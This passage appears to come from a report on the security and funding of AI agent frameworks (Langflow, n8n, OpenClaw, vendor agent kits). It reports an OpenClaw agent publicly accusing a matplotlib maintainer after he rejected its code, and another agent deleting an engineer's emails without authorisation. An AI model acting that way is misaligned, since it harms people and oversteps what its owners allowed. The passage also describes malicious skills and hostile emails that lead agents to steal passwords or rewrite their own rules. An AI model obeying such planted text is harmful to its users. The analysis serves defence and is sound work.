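Automatic login strongly supports the claim. Langflow's developers had already built a login system and documented why nobody should bypass it on a live server. The most likely reason they left it off by default is that people trying a free tool want to start building at once, and some would leave if they first had to configure a superuser account. The default also became harder to change as more people depended on it.

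It is less clear that IBM's way of earning money caused the problem. IBM inherited the default and kept it for well over a year. A volunteer project that wanted users could easily have made the same choice, because almost anyone who publishes software has a reason to remove obstacles for new users. AutoGPT charges for its hosted platform, and a default installation of its self-hosted version let strangers create accounts when sign-up was enabled.

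Langflow could have been easy to adopt without such a risky setting. It could have logged people in automatically only when they connected from the computer running it, and required a password from everyone else. Someone trying it on a laptop would have noticed no difference. The developers would have needed to handle containers and proxies carefully, since these can make a remote visitor appear to be local. But even requiring a password whenever the operator opened the server to a network would have prevented many accidents.

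The consequences were so severe because Langflow runs its users' Python code without a sandbox, so a small mistake in access control gives an attacker control of the server. This would be true whatever the default settings were. CVE-2025-3248 worked on servers that required a login, and CVE-2026-33017 came through a feature that was supposed to work without one. Among the flaws from CISA's list in the table, IBM's description clearly ties only CVE-2026-9198 to automatic login.

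Still, the public-flow feature was a way to make Langflow easier to adopt. Reiter and colleagues point out that it lets outsiders try a flow without installing anything or obtaining a key. A developer can send a manager a link, and the manager can use the agent immediately. The feature could have been safe if the server had run only the stored flow, so the desire for easy sharing created an opportunity for the mistake but did not make it inevitable.

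Incomplete fixes are another part of the explanation. IBM describes one of October's critical flaws as an incomplete repair of an earlier problem with automatic login. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that previous fixes made the tokens expire sooner but did not stop the server from giving them to strangers. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* describes a similar failure in the MCP code, which by default treated callers without a key as the superuser.

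Many of these repairs failed because the developers were trying to keep automatic login as the default while reducing its dangers. Making a superuser token expire after an hour instead of a year does not help much if an attacker can request another. Other repairs failed because of ordinary programming errors. In version 1.7.1, for example, Langflow fixed the flaw that exposed its signing key, then replaced that fix with a more reliable check in 1.9.0.

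Users also bear some responsibility, since automatic login does little harm on a laptop that nobody else can reach. CrowdSec describes Langflow servers that start as internal prototypes and later get a public address. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular gave The Stack a similar account, in which someone puts a server online to show a colleague a flow and nobody takes charge of updating it. Such carelessness is predictable with a tool for quick demonstrations, and its developers should choose the default with that in mind.

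Sunkavally wrote in April 2025 that most exposed servers required a login, while Sherlock suggested in 2026 that many such tools were running with their default authentication settings. Neither gave a count of exposed servers with automatic login on. If Sunkavally was right, the default left fewer servers open than you would expect from the severity scores, although some that required a login would still have accepted the shared superuser password.

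Attacks on Langflow increased sharply in 2026. VulnCheck knew of only one exploited Langflow flaw before that year and added 11 more by mid-August. The default had not changed, so the increase probably came from more exposed servers and closer attention from researchers and attackers. Langflow's stars on GitHub rose from about 50,000 in April 2025 to more than 150,000 in mid-2026, and each published flaw gave people a reason to look for similar ones.

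One of the 11 was CVE-2024-37014, a 2024 flaw that VulnCheck did not list as exploited until August 2026. Sunkavally had called this and several other early reports "questionable" because they seemed to assume that the attacker could already log in or that the server required no login. That objection was reasonable for a server with a working password. But a default installation let anyone log in, so a flaw that seemed to require an account could be open to the whole internet.

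The need for easy adoption therefore explains automatic login well, but it explains only some of the flaws that attackers used. Automatic login probably did the most damage by defeating other protections. For example, Langflow put its code check behind a login in 2025, but automatic login made the check accessible without one again. Turning automatic login off in version 0.5 would have inconvenienced far fewer users than the change in October 2026 did.

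## n8n: workflow automation sold as a service and run by users themselves

Langflow's fixes protected only the operators who installed them. n8n, a Berlin company, makes a tool for automating office work that businesses can download and maintain themselves or pay n8n to host. The usual security argument for paying is that the vendor installs the fixes. In January 2026 n8n announced a flaw with the highest possible severity score, and businesses that ran the tool themselves fared very differently from those that paid for hosting.

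### Fixed steps and model steps

An n8n workflow is a chain of nodes on a canvas, much like AutoGPT's blocks. A trigger node starts the workflow, for example when an email arrives. n8n began as a general automation tool and later shifted its focus to AI. According to Sacra, more than 80% of workflows on the platform involved AI agents by late 2025.

Unlike the other nodes, the AI Agent node lets a model run an agent loop. The user attaches the model, some tools and perhaps a memory, and the rest of the workflow stays fixed. Some of these parts come from LangChain, which *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) lists among n8n's AI components. The invoice firm could have a model read each PDF, use fixed nodes to find the order and compare the totals, and give only the mismatches to an agent that writes to the supplier. That agent would choose what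 to say, but without a payment tool it could not decide whether to pay.

Tang and colleagues examined 6,003 public n8n workflows that use language models. In 42% of them, the model's output passed through fixed logic before it reached an outside service such as email or a database. That logic might only tidy the text, so the figure overstates the amount of checking. In 27%, the output went straight to the outside service. Only 167 workflows, or 2.8%, put a person between the model and the outside service.

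These workflows are mostly templates and demonstrations, so they are weak evidence of what businesses run in private. But people copy templates, and a template without an approval step works much like an unsafe default. Many of the workflows may also predate version 2.6, which n8n released in 2026. According to n8n's *2026, built together*, that version added the option for a person to approve an agent's individual tool calls.

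In one of the templates, someone uploads an invoice to Slack, Claude extracts the details, and ordinary code looks for duplicates and compares the result with a database. Ambiguous cases go to a person. Tang and colleagues point out that these checks don't fully compare the extracted figures with the original document, so a plausible misreading could still get through.

An approval step also has to be connected properly. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of 59 public n8n workflows in which researchers rejected every approval request. Four workflows carried out the action anyway. Three did not check the decision before sending a customer a reply, queuing a video or publishing a post. The fourth followed its rejection branch but then recorded the item as approved. The workflows' builders made these mistakes, and the invoice firm could find one in its own workflow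 by rejecting a single test payment.

### What the licence allows

n8n publishes most of its code under the Sustainable Use License, which it wrote in 2022. n8n's *Community license* sets out three limits. A company may use or change the software only for its own internal business or for non-commercial purposes. It may pass copies on only for non-commercial purposes and free of charge. It may not remove the licence notices. n8n therefore doesn't call itself open source and coined the term "fair-code" instead. AutoGPT's PolyForm Shield is looser, since it permits any purpose except competition.

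"Internal business" covers more than it seems to. n8n's *License FAQ* draws the line at who controls the workflow's logic.

| Free | Needs a paid agreement |
|---|---|
| Running workflows for the company's own business | Hosting n8n so that clients can build workflows |
| Running automations for clients who can't edit them | Letting a product's users design workflows, even through an AI agent |
| Using n8n inside a product whose users only start ready-made automations | Turning n8n's code into a rival automation product |
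| Charging for setup, maintenance and training | Using features that require an enterprise key |

Since March 2022, n8n's licence has allowed others to charge for consulting and support, which helps with security. A firm with no technical staff can now pay a consultant to keep its server up to date instead of using n8n's hosting or doing the work itself.

A more recent change to n8n's guidance on its *Sustainable Use License* probably makes some servers riskier. An older version listed an app that collected its users' logins for HubSpot, a sales database, as an example of what was not allowed. The current FAQ lets an app's users connect their own accounts as long as they can't build workflows, and it lets a freelance consultant keep many clients' logins on one free server.

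### Prices and investors

n8n charges by the completed workflow run, however many steps or users are involved. *n8n Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a listing on Tools.us.org, gives the prices n8n advertised in early November 2026, with annual billing.

| Plan | Monthly price | Runs a month | Who looks after the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | Free | Unlimited | The user |
| Starter | $20 | 2,500 | n8n |
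| Pro | $50 | 10,000 | n8n |
| Business | $800 | 40,000 | The customer |
| Enterprise | Negotiated | Negotiated | Either |

The invoice firm's 30,000 runs a month exceed Pro's limit. The Business plan allows that many, but n8n offers it only to customers who run their own servers. To stay on n8n's hosting, the firm would have to negotiate an Enterprise contract or process three invoices in each run to fit within Pro's limit. n8n's published pricing therefore encourages growing customers to run their own servers, which they must then patch themselves. In May, n8n's price page listed only forum support for Business.

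Because n8n charges by the run, customers can add an approval step to a workflow without paying more. By contrast, AutoGPT charges for most steps, and LangChain used to charge for each pause. In version 2.38, n8n also stopped charging for one kind of safety check, the error workflow. Customers can build one to start when another workflow fails and, for example, alert a member of staff. Its runs used to count towards the monthly allowance.

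n8n does reserve some controls for its larger customers. Login through the company's own system starts with the Business plan. Enterprise adds the ability to send logs to an outside monitoring service and to keep passwords in a separate secret store.

Investors value n8n more highly than LangChain. Sifted's *N8n hits $2.5bn valuation after $180m Series C* (2025) reports that the venture firm Accel led the $180 million round, which valued n8n at $2.5 billion, in October 2025. In May 2026 the German software company SAP invested more than €60 million at a valuation of $5.2 billion, according to Sacra, and agreed to build n8n into Joule Studio, its tool for making agents. Blake's *Enterprise AI Agents Boosted by SAP's $5.2B n8n Deal* (2026) still gave that valuation in late November.

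n8n does not publish its revenue. Its founder and chief executive, Jan Oberhauser, told Bloomberg in October 2025 that revenue had grown tenfold in a year but would not give a figure, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agent Startup n8n Valued at $2.5 Billion After Series C*. The company counts 1.7 million people who build with n8n each month, most of whom may pay nothing.

### Why attackers want an n8n server

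Stanciuc (2026), in *It can literally kill your company*, reports Oberhauser's case for making n8n the layer that connects a business to whichever AI models it chooses. Such a tool has to log in to everything it connects, often with nobody present, so it must store the logins in a form it can use. Encryption protects the logins if the disk is stolen, but an attacker who controls the program can generally decrypt whatever the program can.

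The invoice firm's server would hold logins for the mailbox, the purchasing database, Slack, the model company and the bank. An intruder could write to suppliers from the firm's real address and, as on a Langflow server, bypass any approval step on payments. Amiram Shachar, who runs the security company Upwind, called such servers "a gold mine for attackers" in CyberScoop's *Researchers rush to warn defenders of max-severity defect in n8n*. Some attackers have also tried to steal credentials from n8n through malicious packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, according to Hive Pro's *Ni8mare in n8n*.

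Besides using logins with narrow permissions, a firm can keep its logins in a separate secret store. This helps mainly because the firm can replace every login from one place after a break-in. n8n offers this feature only to Enterprise customers, although a small firm with a bank login on its server needs it just as much.

### Ni8mare and the other flaws

Three serious flaws became public within about a month. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) lists the affected and repaired versions.

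| Flaw | What it allowed | Versions affected | Repaired in | Public since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68613, critical | A logged-in user could run code on the server | From 0.211.0 | 1.120.4, 1.121.1 and 1.122.0 | December 2025 |
| CVE-2026-21858 (Ni8mare), 10.0 | A stranger could read files and in some cases take over the server | 1.65.0 to 1.120.4 | 1.121.0 | 7 January 2026 |
| CVE-2026-21877, 10.0 | A user with sufficient rights could run code on the server | Before 1.121.3 | 1.121.3 | 7 January 2026 |

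Researchers at the security company Cyera found Ni8mare and reported it on 9 November 2025. n8n began work the next day and released a fix on 18 November. The flaw was in the way n8n handled web forms. n8n's *Security Advisory* first listed only certain forms as vulnerable, and the company later added forms without a file-upload field. Operators who couldn't update could protect themselves by closing their public forms and webhooks, the addresses at which other programs send data to n8n.

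Careful users could install a security update and still be vulnerable. Those who responded to the December announcement by installing 1.120.4 fixed the first flaw but were still exposed to Ni8mare, which n8n had not yet mentioned. Version 1.121.0 fixed Ni8mare but not the first flaw. Users needed version 1.121.3 or later to be safe from all three flaws.

The evidence of attacks is strongest for the December flaw. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-68613* links to a February 2026 report by the internet company Akamai on Zerobot, malware that targeted n8n. CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited on 11 March, according to GCVE, another public register. SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities* reports that US federal agencies had two weeks to install the fix.

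An attacker needs an account to use that flaw, but Intel 471's *CVE-2025-68613* describes this as a minor obstacle. Some servers let anyone register, attackers can guess or reuse passwords, and they could also use Ni8mare to gain access. By 12 January, someone had published code that combined the two flaws to run commands on a server without an account.

Nobody had reported a successful attack through Ni8mare alone when it became public, though CyberScoop quotes Shachar as saying that traffic aimed at n8n servers had risen noticeably. Bangladesh's national response team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, later found 35 vulnerable addresses in the country and saw attempted attacks on some of them, according to its *Critical Vulnerability in n8n (CVE-2026-21858) affects Hosts in Bangladesh*.

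More flaws followed, and Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable machines, eventually tracked seven critical ones in n8n, including CVE-2026-27495, which has a severity score of 9.4.

### Who got the fix

n8n updated the affected servers on its Cloud service itself. Its notice is inconsistent about when. One passage says the company had already finished, and another promises to finish within 12 hours. Either way, hosted customers were safe at about the time the flaw became public, without having to do anything.

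Self-hosted users did much worse. When Cyera published its findings, the fix had been out for 50 days, but Cyera estimated that about 100,000 servers were affected. TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* reports that Shadowserver still found almost 60,000 affected servers after the announcement.

The 60,000 figure probably overstates how many servers an attacker could have broken into. A server was vulnerable only if it had an active public form of the right kind, which an outside scan can't easily detect. But the scans miss servers that can't be reached from the internet, and an intruder already inside a company's network could attack those.

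If the two counts are comparable, about 40% of the exposed servers were updated or taken offline soon after the announcement. That suggests many operators had ignored a routine release but acted once they knew what it fixed. n8n had said nothing about the flaw for seven weeks, explaining that it wanted customers to have a chance to update before attackers learned of it. An announcement on 18 November would have put every server at risk at once, but the silence also left self-hosted users with no reason to hurry. They had almost no time to update after the announcement, because an outside researcher published a working attack the same day, according to Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026).

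Delay harms hosted customers much less, because the vendor can repair their servers before it tells anyone. In this case, hosting was much safer, as claimed.

n8n doesn't normally patch its hosted customers' servers this way, however. When a customer asked whether Cloud always received security fixes automatically, a reply in the advisory's thread was "Usually you need to update yourself". Under n8n's rules in September 2025, the company emailed customers who had not updated for 120 days and updated their servers after a further 30. On that schedule, a customer who had last updated on 17 November could have stayed open to Ni8mare until mid-April. Customers now choose their version and control when automatic updates happen, according to n8n's *Update your version*.

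A Pro customer had complained in a forum post, *Manual upgrades in cloud with single instance owner*, about having to watch n8n's release notes around the clock. Only one person in a company could start an update, and that person might be on holiday. The customer assumed that n8n would protect its own service in an emergency but didn't want to rely on "an implicit commitment". n8n did step in for Ni8mare, and it could promise to install critical fixes on every Cloud server within a few days, whatever update settings each customer has chosen.

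### Many customers' passwords in one place

The Ni8mare figures don't reflect one risk of hosting, which is that a flaw in the systems n8n uses to manage Cloud could expose a very large number of customers at once. To steal passwords from 1,000 self-hosted servers, an attacker has to break into each one, and some will be up to date or out of reach. Hosted servers also run the same code as self-hosted ones, and Red Hot Cyber's *Critical n8n Vulnerability* (2026) reports that CVE-2026-21877 threatened both.

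For a firm deciding where to put its invoices, the chance that someone will steal its passwords matters more than the concentration. A firm with nobody to install updates is probably safer on Cloud, because n8n has a security team and would lose customers after a breach. A firm with competent staff can keep its server on a private network, which Cloud can't match, and close any form the public doesn't need. Banks and suppliers have more reason to worry about concentration, because they would have to deal with all the affected firms in the same week.

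Self-hosting can also concentrate risk. The licence now allows a consultant to keep 50 clients' logins on one free server. The consultant has no security team, and all 50 clients depend on that one person to install the next fix.

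## OpenClaw: a free personal agent with an open marketplace of add-ons

LangChain, AutoGPT, IBM and n8n give software away and sell something related to it. OpenClaw, a free personal agent that people run on their own computers, has no paid product. Its users pay model companies, and the project depends on donations, volunteers and staff lent by other firms. It is therefore a good test of the argument that a project without revenue can't pay anyone to review its code and so leaves its users less safe.

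### From weekend project to foundation

Peter Steinberger, a programmer in Vienna, built the first version of OpenClaw because he wanted such an agent and couldn't find one. According to Willison (2026), the first change to the code was on 25 November 2025, and less than three months later 600 contributors had made 10,000 changes. Steinberger called the agent Clawd, a pun on Claude, until Anthropic's lawyers asked for a different name, according to *Introducing OpenClaw*. Willison also examined the project's file history, which shows the name as Clawdbot in early January 2026, Moltbot on 27 January and OpenClaw three days later. By late August the project had about 388,000 stars on GitHub, more than twice as many as Langflow.

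In February Steinberger announced on his blog, steipete, that he was joining OpenAI and that OpenClaw would move to a foundation. He wrote that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company, but that he had already spent 13 years building a company and did not want to do it again.

The foundation opened in July and gave the project its first full-time team. OpenClaw described it as a US non-profit and named ten staff, six of them engineers, while LangChain employs 435 people. If each of the ten costs $200,000 a year, the guess used earlier for LangChain, the foundation's staff costs $2 million a year.

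The University of Michigan is the largest donor. Others include OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company, though the announcement gave no amounts. Many sponsors contribute work instead of money. Tencent supplies full-time maintainers, Red Hat has a team that includes a core maintainer, and Vercel, Cloudflare, Convex and GitHub provide infrastructure.

OpenAI has unusual influence for a sponsor. It donates money and free use of its models, and it employs Steinberger, who still makes OpenClaw's technical decisions and runs an OpenAI team called Claw Labs. The foundation wants OpenClaw to be "the Switzerland of AI", neutral among model companies. If a change made rival models work better and OpenAI's worse, Steinberger would have to choose between his employer and his project. The best safeguard is the MIT licence, because it lets anyone unhappy with his choice develop and sell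 a separate version, which AutoGPT's platform licence forbids.

In a blog post this autumn, OpenClaw announced OpenClaw Enterprise, an open-source platform for managing agents in sensitive environments. LangChain charges businesses for that kind of product. In October the OpenClaw Foundation also won control of the .claw top-level domain, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Foundation wins ICANN application for .claw top-level domain* (2026). The foundation could eventually earn its own income by selling .claw addresses.

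### Always on, with the owner's access

Users talk to OpenClaw through a chat app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack. According to AI Engineer, it can manage email and calendars, operate a web browser, open files and run shell commands. A clerk on a train could ask it to deal with the morning's invoices, and it would use the clerk's own accounts to open the mailbox, read the PDFs and log in to the bank.

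A program called the gateway connects the chat apps, the model and the tools. The installer on OpenClaw's introductory page sets it up as a background service, so it keeps running when nobody is using it. *Agents Unleashed* describes the text files that serve as the agent's memory. One file contains facts about the user, SOUL.md contains rules for the agent's behaviour, and HEARTBEAT.md contains instructions on when and how to connect to other applications. The agent can edit these files, including its own rules. If it follows instructions in a hostile email and adds a line to one of them, that line could affect every later conversation.

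AutoGPT's first version ran a similar loop but by default asked for the user's approval before each step. OpenClaw's latest major version, released in August 2026, leaves sandboxing and approvals off until the user turns them on, according to Simplify's *OpenClaw Foundation*. The Cloud Security Alliance found that the agent's passwords and keys were stored unencrypted in ordinary files. The August version added a dedicated store for them, but they are still unencrypted on disk, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article from The Register.

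Users pay for the model, and OpenClaw's maintainers earn none of that money. An agent that checks for new messages every half hour, at two cents a check, costs about $29 a month before it does any work. In early 2026, the introductory page recommended an Anthropic subscription, at up to $200 a month, partly because Anthropic's best model resisted prompt injection better. The free agent's resistance to attack therefore depended on how much its user could pay another company.

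### How a skill works

Users extend the agent with skills, add-ons that they can download from a public marketplace called ClawHub. The main part of a skill is a text file, SKILL.md, with plain-language instructions for a job. A skill for checking invoices might specify where to find the purchase orders, which totals to compare and whom to email about a difference. Some skills also contain scripts. The agent loads a skill when a request seems to match the skill's description.

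Plain text can do as much damage here as code, because the agent has a shell and follows the text. Someone could add a sentence to the invoice skill instructing the agent to collect the clerk's saved passwords and send them to a stranger. This is harder to prevent than ordinary prompt injection. An agent should never take orders from a supplier's PDF, so model companies can train models to ignore any it contains. They can't do the same for skills, because an agent has to follow a skill's instructions to use it.

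Ordinary security scanners look for known patterns in code. *ASTELD* (2026) describes them as fundamentally insufficient for skills, because an attacker can phrase a harmful instruction in countless ways. Legitimate skills also look suspicious. For example, an accounting skill has to read a password and send data to a website, and only its purpose distinguishes it from one that steals information.

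*Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) explains that a user only has to ask for a skill in a message, and the agent finds and installs it. If the agent isn't sure which skill the user means, it searches ClawHub and takes the top result. OpenClaw comes with ClawHub connected, but in ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, two related but stricter agents, the user has to install the connection first.

### What the audits found

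In late January 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish on ClawHub. Koi Security audited the marketplace and on 1 February disclosed a coordinated campaign, later named ClawHavoc. *ASTELD* reports the results of Koi's audit and of a larger scan by Bitdefender. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, reports two more audits, by VirusTotal and Snyk.

| Auditor | Skills examined | Result | Share |
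|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | 341 malicious | 12% |
| Bitdefender | More than 10,700 | At least 824 malicious | About 8% |
| VirusTotal | More than 3,016 | Hundreds with malicious characteristics | Not given |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 283 that exposed passwords or keys | 7.1% |

Snyk's figure measures carelessness, since a skill can leak its user's keys into a log without any bad intent. The other three measure malice, but they count the skills listed in the marketplace, not how often people installed them. A few attackers uploaded most of the malicious skills. By 5 February another security company, Antiy, had attributed at least 1,184 to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). A user who picked a well-known skill was therefore probably much safer than a 12% rate suggests.

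The attackers knew this, so they copied the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts and ratings, which pushed the fakes up the rankings. An agent that installs the top result would have been easy to fool. *SoK* adds that some malicious skills had very broad descriptions, so the agent would load them for many kinds of tasks. Once installed, the malicious skills stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to users' model accounts.

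OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal scan every skill, and later added its own scanner and one from NVIDIA that looks for hidden instructions. But in June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) still reported new malicious skills, including two that stole data from Macs.

Scanners also give conflicting results. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an analysis of 67,453 submissions to ClawHub by three scanning tools. Of the skills that at least one tool flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and just 0.69% by all three. Blocking only the skills that all three flagged would therefore let nearly all the flagged skills through, while blocking every flagged skill would stop many legitimate ones. In one month this spring, the team closed more than 700 moderation cases, about 460 of which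 were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious.

### Flaws in the agent and exposed computers

The agent's own code had serious flaws too. In January the security company DepthFirst found that a malicious web page could take over the agent of anyone who opened it. University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that the page stole a login token through the victim's browser, so even a computer that accepted no connections from the internet was vulnerable. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.1.29, before the flaw became public on 3 February. WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory from Western Australia's government security centre, lists six more flaws in earlier versions, with a severity score of 9.3.

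Attackers could also reach OpenClaw through software it relied on. In early 2026 someone stole the publishing credentials of the maintainer of Axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and released a malicious version that affected some computers running OpenClaw. OpenClaw's maintainers have since reduced the number of outside packages in the core program.

Several companies have counted OpenClaw installations that anyone on the internet can reach. Firecrawl cites a Bitsight scan that found more than 40,000, 63% of them open to remote attack. CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* gives a count of more than 135,000, many with safeguards turned off. *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) reports the highest count, from the spring. As with Langflow, the scanners may have counted differently, so the rise from 40,000 to 245,000 is only rough evidence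 of growth.

CertiK considers bad configuration at least as dangerous as flaws in the code. OpenClaw is designed for one trusted person per agent, and connecting an agent to a group chat or a public address breaks that condition even if the code has no flaws. The invoice firm would break it by letting suppliers message the clerk's agent directly.

Steinberger made this point in OpenClaw's reply to *Agents of Chaos*, a February study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. He objected that they had given the agents broad shell access, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as normal. His criticism of the first two conditions is fair, but running without a sandbox was the default, and it still was in August.

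### Harm without an attacker

Some of the harm involved no attacker. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts. In February an account that appeared to belong to an OpenClaw agent submitted a small speed improvement to the project, which Shambaugh rejected. Willison recounts that the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice. It isn't clear what the agent's owner had asked for, but someone who wanted to contribute code would have gained nothing from publicly attacking the maintainer.

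In another case, an agent deleted emails from a Meta engineer's Gmail account without authorisation, according to *OpenClaw Release Radar*.

Scanning add-on skills would not have prevented either incident, because the agents used ordinary publishing and email tools that their owners had presumably given them on purpose. Requiring approval before any public or irreversible action would have helped, as would an email login that could read and write messages but not delete them.

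### Approvals, blocked installs and NemoClaw

The maintainers know that approval steps often fail. OpenClaw's security plan describes users who get more requests than they can read and soon switch to "YOLO mode", which turns the requests off. The project has tried to reduce and improve these requests. OpenClaw now looks inside nested commands, so a harmful command can't be concealed inside a harmless one, and highlights what it finds for the user. An optional automatic mode applies fixed rules first and has a reviewer check low-risk actions that the rules don't cover, while people remain responsible for the rest.

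ClawHub can now attach a verdict to each version of a plugin (an add-on that contains code). OpenClaw refuses to install a version that ClawHub has marked as malicious and quarantined. Users can still install plugins from elsewhere, and the maintainers regard this as the user's right because the user owns the computer.

They have found it harder to change the defaults. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), they say users complained about tighter restrictions on the agent's workspace, but looser ones could expose the project to security incidents. Version 2.0 made installation quicker by postponing the complicated settings, so a new user is less likely to see the sandbox option before giving the agent its first job.

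People who want stricter settings can get them from third parties. SecurityWeek describes SecureClaw, a free tool that runs 55 checks on an installation and can tighten its settings. NVIDIA offers NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw with NVIDIA's open models and OpenShell, a protected environment for running the agent. The operator writes policy files that set what the agent may access and which network connections it may make. The invoice firm's policy could allow access only to the mail server, the order database and the bank. This would make it difficult to send a stolen password to a stranger but, like any sandbox, would not prevent a wrong payment.

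NVIDIA earns money from the chips that agents run on, so it gains if businesses feel safe enough to use more agents. ET Newsroom, a University of Texas publication, calls NemoClaw "platform strategy" rather than altruism. NVIDIA therefore has a commercial reason to supply the strict defaults that are unpopular in the free project.

The protective layer has also had flaws. In April, the security company Cyera disclosed four, the worst of which, rated 9.6, let an attacker write files outside the OpenShell sandbox. OpenClaw's maintainers fixed it, so the mistake may have been in how OpenClaw used the sandbox rather than in NVIDIA's code. Security NEXT, a Japanese news site, reported in August 2026 that NVIDIA had released updates for several flaws in NemoClaw and OpenShell themselves. A sandbox is one more program for the operator to keep up to date, but it also adds a second layer that an attacker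 has to get through.

### Who paid for the review

GitHub recorded 1,309 reports of flaws in OpenClaw between 10 January and 30 April, before the foundation opened, or about 12 a day. The maintainers, most of whom had day jobs, published 535 as real flaws and closed 746 as invalid, leaving 28 undecided. They also dealt with contributors who used AI to submit hundreds of changes at once, and with others who copied people's work to build a reputation on the project.

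The number of invalid reports should be treated with some caution because the project decides which reports count as invalid. Steinberger's examples include "plugins execute code" and complaints about the risks of a dangerous optional mode. He is right that these aren't programming errors, but as with LangChain, a rule that excludes expected behaviour also excludes arguments about whether that behaviour is safe.

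Outsiders did some of the security work. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort reports that his company's AI system had found 15 flaws by mid-February, and that very few people had been auditing the code. The audit was free for OpenClaw and brought the company publicity.

Sponsors later paid for more thorough work. Under OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme that helps open-source maintainers find and fix flaws, the security company Trail of Bits examined OpenClaw with AI tools and human reviewers. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws: two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. A recurring problem was that an agent partway through a long task could keep using access its owner had withdrawn. OpenClaw fixed everything that needed action. It also has 148 automatic checks that search new code for mistakes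 identified in earlier reports or reviews.

OpenClaw has therefore been able to pay for review without revenue, at least since the spring. Companies with plenty of money have sometimes done worse. LangChain had never paid a researcher more than $125 before LangGrinch, and Langflow, while owned by IBM, took months to fix a flaw.

But OpenClaw got help with its security because it was already famous. Microsoft, NVIDIA and Red Hat build products on it, and security companies get attention for finding flaws in it. A free agent with a thousandth of its users would have many of the same flaws but wouldn't get an audit from Trail of Bits.

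The help also came late. The volunteers were fixing flaws in a program that already had access to people's email, and ClawHub opened with almost no vetting. Money would have helped somewhat with the vetting. At 15 minutes each, reviewing the 56,000 skills that ClawHub hosted by July would take 14,000 hours, or about a year's work for eight people. The foundation's six engineers can't review them all, but they could check the few hundred most popular skills by hand.

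Other protections would have cost very little. If ClawHub had limited each new account to ten skills, the twelve accounts behind ClawHavoc could have published only 120 skills instead of 1,184. The attackers could have opened more accounts, but each would have had to wait a week before publishing, and a hundred new accounts are easier to notice than twelve.

Lack of money may also have made releases less reliable. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a large AI-assisted rewrite that broke many existing skills because the project had no stable rules for how skills connect to the program. The maintainers acknowledged a "rough week" after two releases in April. People who have had trouble with updates are slower to install the next one, even when it contains a security fix. The foundation now offers a version that changes less often and gets fixes for longer. Paid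 staff are more likely to do this kind of tedious maintenance.

Sponsors also have their own priorities. Steinberger writes that most of the security work deals with threats to agents that several people share, which most users never face. Those threats matter a great deal to Microsoft, Red Hat and Atlassian, whose customers are businesses. Someone with one agent on a laptop would probably gain more from having the sandbox on by default. The project already has a sandbox, so turning it on by default wouldn't require more revenue, but it would bring more complaints from users whose agents suddenly couldn't reach their files.

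## Free agent kits from model and cloud companies

OpenClaw's sponsors help pay for a project that none of them owns. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also write their own agent frameworks, often called agent kits, and charge nothing for them. All five can afford large security teams, and they also train language models, so they can work on an agent's safety in both the model and the framework. If a rich sponsor makes a framework safer, the effect should be visible in these kits.

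### What each company sells alongside its kit

The companies can give the kits away because every agent run uses something they sell. When OpenAI added file, shell and sandbox features to its kit in April 2026, it charged only its usual rates for tokens and tools, according to OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026). Google describes its kit as open to any model but optimised for Gemini and Google's other products. Microsoft (2026) presents its framework as the first step on a route from the developer's own computer to Foundry, its cloud platform for AI.

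| Kit | Licence | Models | What the company sells with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | MIT | OpenAI's by default, others through adapters | Tokens, hosted tools, hosted agents |
| Claude Agent SDK | Anthropic's commercial terms | Claude | Tokens, hosted agents |
| Google Agent Development Kit (ADK) | Apache 2.0 | Any, but optimised for Gemini | Tokens, Google Cloud |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | MIT | OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Ollama and others | Foundry and other cloud services |
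| Amazon Strands Agents | Apache 2.0 | Amazon Bedrock by default, others possible | Bedrock and other cloud services |

Anthropic's kit is the only one of the five that isn't open source. Developers may build it into products they sell, but Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* says that the company's commercial terms govern its use, except for components with their own licence.

OpenAI and Anthropic also sell a hosted alternative. The free kit runs the agent loop inside the developer's own application, while OpenAI's Agents API and Anthropic's Managed Agents run it on the company's servers. A developer who starts with the kit and later wants to stop managing servers can pay the company for hosting as well as model use.

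### The price of a 30-step task

Suppose a supplier's annual statement doesn't match the invoice firm's records, and the clerk asks an agent to find the difference. The agent calls the model 30 times. The first call contains 5,000 tokens, made up of instructions, tool descriptions and the request. Each step then adds 2,000 tokens to the history, 500 from the model and 1,500 from a tool.

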